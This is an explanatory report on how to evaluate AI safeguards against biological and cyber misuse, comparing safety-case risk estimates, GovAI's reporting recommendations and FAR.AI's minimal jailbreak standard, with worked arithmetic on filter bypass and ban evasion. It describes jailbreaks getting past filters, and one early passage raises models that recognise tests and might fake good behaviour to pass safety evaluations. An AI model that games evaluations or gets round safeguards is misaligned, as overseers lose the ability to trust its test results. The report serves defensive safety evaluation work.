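The safety case works only while the safeguards stay in place. As evidence that they will, the imaginary developer cites its own procedures and its belief that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That argument is reasonable when the threat comes from novices, but a company that expects a foreign state to try to steal its weights couldn't make it.

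The evidence about the model's own behaviour may also be out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Anthropic's 5.2 models sometimes say they may be in a test, so a developer would now need new evidence on this point.

The AI Security Institute presents the method as one way to justify a release. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that a developer could instead show that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or work to help society withstand attacks.

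### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's 2026 report covers only biological misuse. Most of its recommendations are about what to measure and publish so that outsiders can compare companies' safeguards.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by type of biological risk and the false positive rate on harmless prompts | Companies describe their own safeguards in their own terms, and an average can hide a weak area |
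| Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | A block rate doesn't show how much work a bypass takes or what an attacker gains from it |
| Judge the safeguards for each major way of deploying the model | One model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers |
| State how safeguards must strengthen as biological uplift grows within a capability tier | A model can become much more useful to an attacker without crossing the next threshold |
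| Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings | Test results go out of date |
| Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science | Strict filters block legitimate research |
| Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the restrictions | A vetted account is valuable to an attacker |

The recommendation on bypasses includes measuring how capable a model remains once jailbroken, which most published tests leave out. If a skilled tester gets past the filters of two models in 20 hours each, a table of hours alone would rate them equal, even if one jailbroken model answers 80 per cent of an expert biology test correctly and the other 30 per cent, perhaps because the jailbreak impairs it.

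Recent Claude models show why safeguards might need to strengthen within a tier. Graders estimated that version 5.2 saved much more time on some biology work than Opus 5.5 did, yet it stayed below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes a series of warning levels between thresholds. If a company sets these levels in advance, it has less room for motivated reasoning once it has seen the results. According to the post, Anthropic introduced protective measures related to CB-2 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that neither model reached that threshold. The caution may have been justified, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the threshold.

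GovAI's seven recommendations don't include a pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* acknowledges that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results from every layer into "safeguard levels", which could show whether a deployment is adequate against a particular kind of attacker. Averaging the results would let a service with strong filters score well even if it never banned anyone, while using the lowest score would penalise a service whose filters make up for weak identity checks.

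Some biological models also need a different kind of test, because a benchmark that counts refusals would reveal almost nothing about them. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), models built specifically for biology can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends mostly on external controls. The paper describes access control as the most important layer because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others.

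### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI avoids saying how much protection is enough. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* report, that would require detailed risk modelling for many kinds of attackers, but a minimum is much simpler to define: developers should use known defences that are already common in the industry to stop attacks that are easy to find.

Version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. FAR.AI lists common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. The developer must have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of these kinds can reliably get usable help with these weapons or attacks. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers, including filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals,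 so that one layer can catch what another misses.

Every defence needed to meet the minimum standard is publicly described and already used by more than one leading developer, so a company that fails can't blame a lack of known methods. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in their own purchasing or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It also argues that a common standard matters because an attacker refused by one model will probably try others.

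The wording is somewhat ambiguous. If "reliably" means what it does in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, a jailbreak that works on 70 per cent of biology requests wouldn't count against a developer. A minimum based on existing practice also can't require a defence that nobody has built yet, so all the leading developers could pass even if a new model made every current filter inadequate.

The three proposals measure different things, so a developer could do well on one and badly on another.

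| | Example safety case | GovAI's recommendations | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Estimated yearly harm | Comparable reports | Pass or fail |
| Pass mark | A threshold that the developer sets | None yet | No easy, reliable jailbreak of the listed kinds |
| Bans and identity checks | Tested separately, then added to the estimate | In a preliminary framework | Not tested |
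| Products and hosts | One imaginary service | Each major deployment | The provider's API |
| Harmless requests blocked | Not in the estimate | Reported | Not counted |

FAR.AI's minimum is a good first check because it takes few resources and an outsider can run it. A developer that passes should still publish what GovAI asks for. Only the risk estimate addresses how much harm remains, but it is also the easiest of the three to get wrong.

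### What gets through, with and without the host

A simpler estimate than Clymer and colleagues' shows how much depends on the host. Say that 1,000 people a year try to use Tern, the invented coding assistant, for a serious attack. Two per cent get past the filters, 25 per cent of those escape a ban for long enough to get the help they need, and 10 per cent of the people who get help succeed:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5 successful attacks a year

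If all 1,000 had the weights, nobody would have to get past Tern's filters or avoid its bans, so both of those factors would become 1:

1,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.10 = 100 successful attacks a year

The second figure is 200 times as high, although the model is equally capable in both cases. Both figures overstate the uplift, because some of these people would have succeeded with other tools. If 3 per cent of them would have, Tern adds 70 successes a year without the host and 0.35 with it.

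#### When the safeguards fail together

Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if 25 per cent of the people who got past the filters escape a ban. A developer that tests its bans separately may have measured the 25 per cent among attackers in general. People who are good at getting past filters are probably also good at avoiding bans and carrying out attacks. In the table below, the averages match Tern's original figures, but 40 of the 1,000 attackers are highly skilled.

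| | 40 skilled attackers | 960 others | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the filters | 40% | 0.42% | 2% |
| Can escape a ban | 90% | 22.3% | 25% |
| Succeed if helped | 40% | 8.75% | 10% |
| Successes a year with the host | 5.76 | 0.08 | 5.84 |
| Successes a year without the host | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The number of successes is nearly 12 times the original estimate when the provider hosts the model, although every average is the same. That number is still 100 when the provider doesn't host the model, because the filters and bans no longer affect anyone.

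Safeguards can also fail together because one depends on another. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the classifiers log suspicious requests, and repeated ones lead to a ban. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also prevent the account from being flagged. Suppose such a jailbreak becomes public and works on Tern for one month, during which 90 per cent of attackers get past the filters and nobody gets banned. That month would produce 7.5 successes, compared with about 0.46 in the other 11 months combined.

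The Frontier Model Forum says developers test safeguards individually and in combination. Testing them individually locates a weakness more precisely, while combined tests can reveal failures among safeguards that work on their own. Tern's developer needs the combined test for its estimate. It could follow the same testers from their first request until they are banned or get a usable answer, and count how many get the answer.

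#### Why a developer should publish both figures

If Tern's developer published only the 0.5, customers wouldn't know how much their safety depended on the developer keeping control of the weights. Publishing only the 100 would make a carefully filtered service look as dangerous as a model anyone can download.

The two figures together also help the developer decide what to improve. A 0.5 per cent chance of the weights becoming public at the start of the year would add about 0.5 expected successes (0.005 × 100), as many as get through the hosted service. A 2 per cent chance would add four times as many, and better security for the weights would then probably prevent more harm than better filters.

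The figure of 100 applies if every attacker can obtain and run the weights. Far fewer people would have access if a thief kept the only copy, and many attackers lack the hardware to run a large model. But attackers could train the model further and raise the 10 per cent success rate, so a developer also needs a worst-case test of the weights.

Some evaluators already collect evidence for both figures. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

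### Objections and replies

Red-teamers may be less capable than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose limiting the developer's claim to novice attackers and hiring testers who are better than novices. They would choose people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, give them at least the resources and information a novice would have, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. This addresses skill well, but attackers also far outnumber testers. If one person in 500 would think of a way through, a team of 20 has a 4 per cent chance of finding it, while 1,000 attackers have an 86 per cent chance. Testing therefore has to continue after release, with a bounty open to many people. The developer should not use such tests to support claims about attackers as capable as a state.

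Safeguards can change weekly, so a test result may be out of date when the developer publishes it. To keep up, the developer can run an automated set of attacks on every update and bring back human specialists when a change is large enough to matter. This is practical because FAR.AI designed its combinations of techniques to test thousands of prompts quickly. The developer should compare the automated results with the last full test as well as with the previous week's version. Ten updates that each let through an extra 0.2 per cent of attackers would double Tern's rate from 2 to 4 per cent, even though no single update would look alarming.

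Strict filters can push defenders to other models, as happened to Hugging Face's security team. A tester who counts only attackers would miss this harm. By the original estimate, halving the share of attackers who get past Tern's filters would prevent 0.25 successful attacks a year. Suppose attackers using other tools succeed 150 times a year, and blocking defenders raises this number by 1 per cent. The stricter filters would then cause 1.5 extra successful attacks a year, six times as many as they prevented. Nobody has measured these effects for a real model, but a developer can at least report how often it blocks defenders and how long they wait for vetted access. GovAI's recommendations on false positives and trusted access would help.

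The objection that developers choose their own thresholds is harder to answer. An honest calculation won't protect anyone if the company picks a limit it already meets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to companies' non-public information, verify their safety claims, and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors could catch a company that misreported its results or raised its limit without disclosing it. But someone other than the company would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the limit would have to be specific enough for auditors to check.

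### How measurable companies' commitments are

Published safety frameworks rarely contain such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

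Two kinds of measurable threshold belong together. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might commit that if novices using the model can complete 40 per cent of a set of attack-planning tasks, specialists must need more than 80 hours to get past its safeguards. If the safeguards fell short, the company would pause development or deployment until they improved. An outsider could check each part of that commitment.

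Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

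The scores are low partly because the field is new and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that combined the best commitments its peers had already made would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and caution that the scores show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

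Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that vaguely promises "appropriate" safeguards would be harder to penalise than one that promises 80 hours.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Seven experts graded nine companies' frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

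These grades combine risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, so they don't show how measurable a company's thresholds are. The recommendations are more useful for that. The reviewers told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. They found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. They also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause.

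The index and the 2025 assessment use different methods, so a B- can't be compared with 34 per cent. The index only includes evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the list of cyber uses that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July.

### When to test again

Even a measurable commitment needs a rule for when old test results no longer apply. Each kind of change is likely to affect particular factors in the residual-risk estimate, so a developer can retest those factors first and doesn't always have to repeat every test.

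| Event | What may change in the estimate | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The share who get past the filters; the success rate of those helped | Capabilities without safeguards, then the complete service |
| New host | The share who get past the filters; the share who escape a ban | Filters on the host's servers; staged misuse through the host's accounts |
| New product feature, such as memory between sessions | The share who get past the filters; the success rate of those helped | Red-teaming of that feature, including long tasks |
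| New retention term | The share who escape a ban | Staged misuse over several weeks under the new term |
| Public jailbreak | The number of attempts; the share who get past the filters | The jailbreak and variations on it, on every affected model and host |

If Tern let customers stop storing requests and the share of attackers who escaped a ban rose from 25 to 60 per cent, the estimate would rise from 0.5 to 1.2 successes a year. The developer could detect the change by repeating the staged misuse, without paying for another 80-hour attack on the unchanged filters.

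The developer controls most of these events and can test before the change reaches customers. A public jailbreak comes without warning, so the developer has to decide in advance how quickly it will retest and at what point it will restrict access.

AISI adds that a safety case may need revising when the non-AI parts of an attack become easier. If cheaper laboratory equipment doubled the success rate of people who had received help, the expected number of successes would double even though the model and its safeguards had not changed. Attackers may also keep a working jailbreak secret for months. A claim should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of triggers, so that the developer tests again even when nothing seems to have happened.
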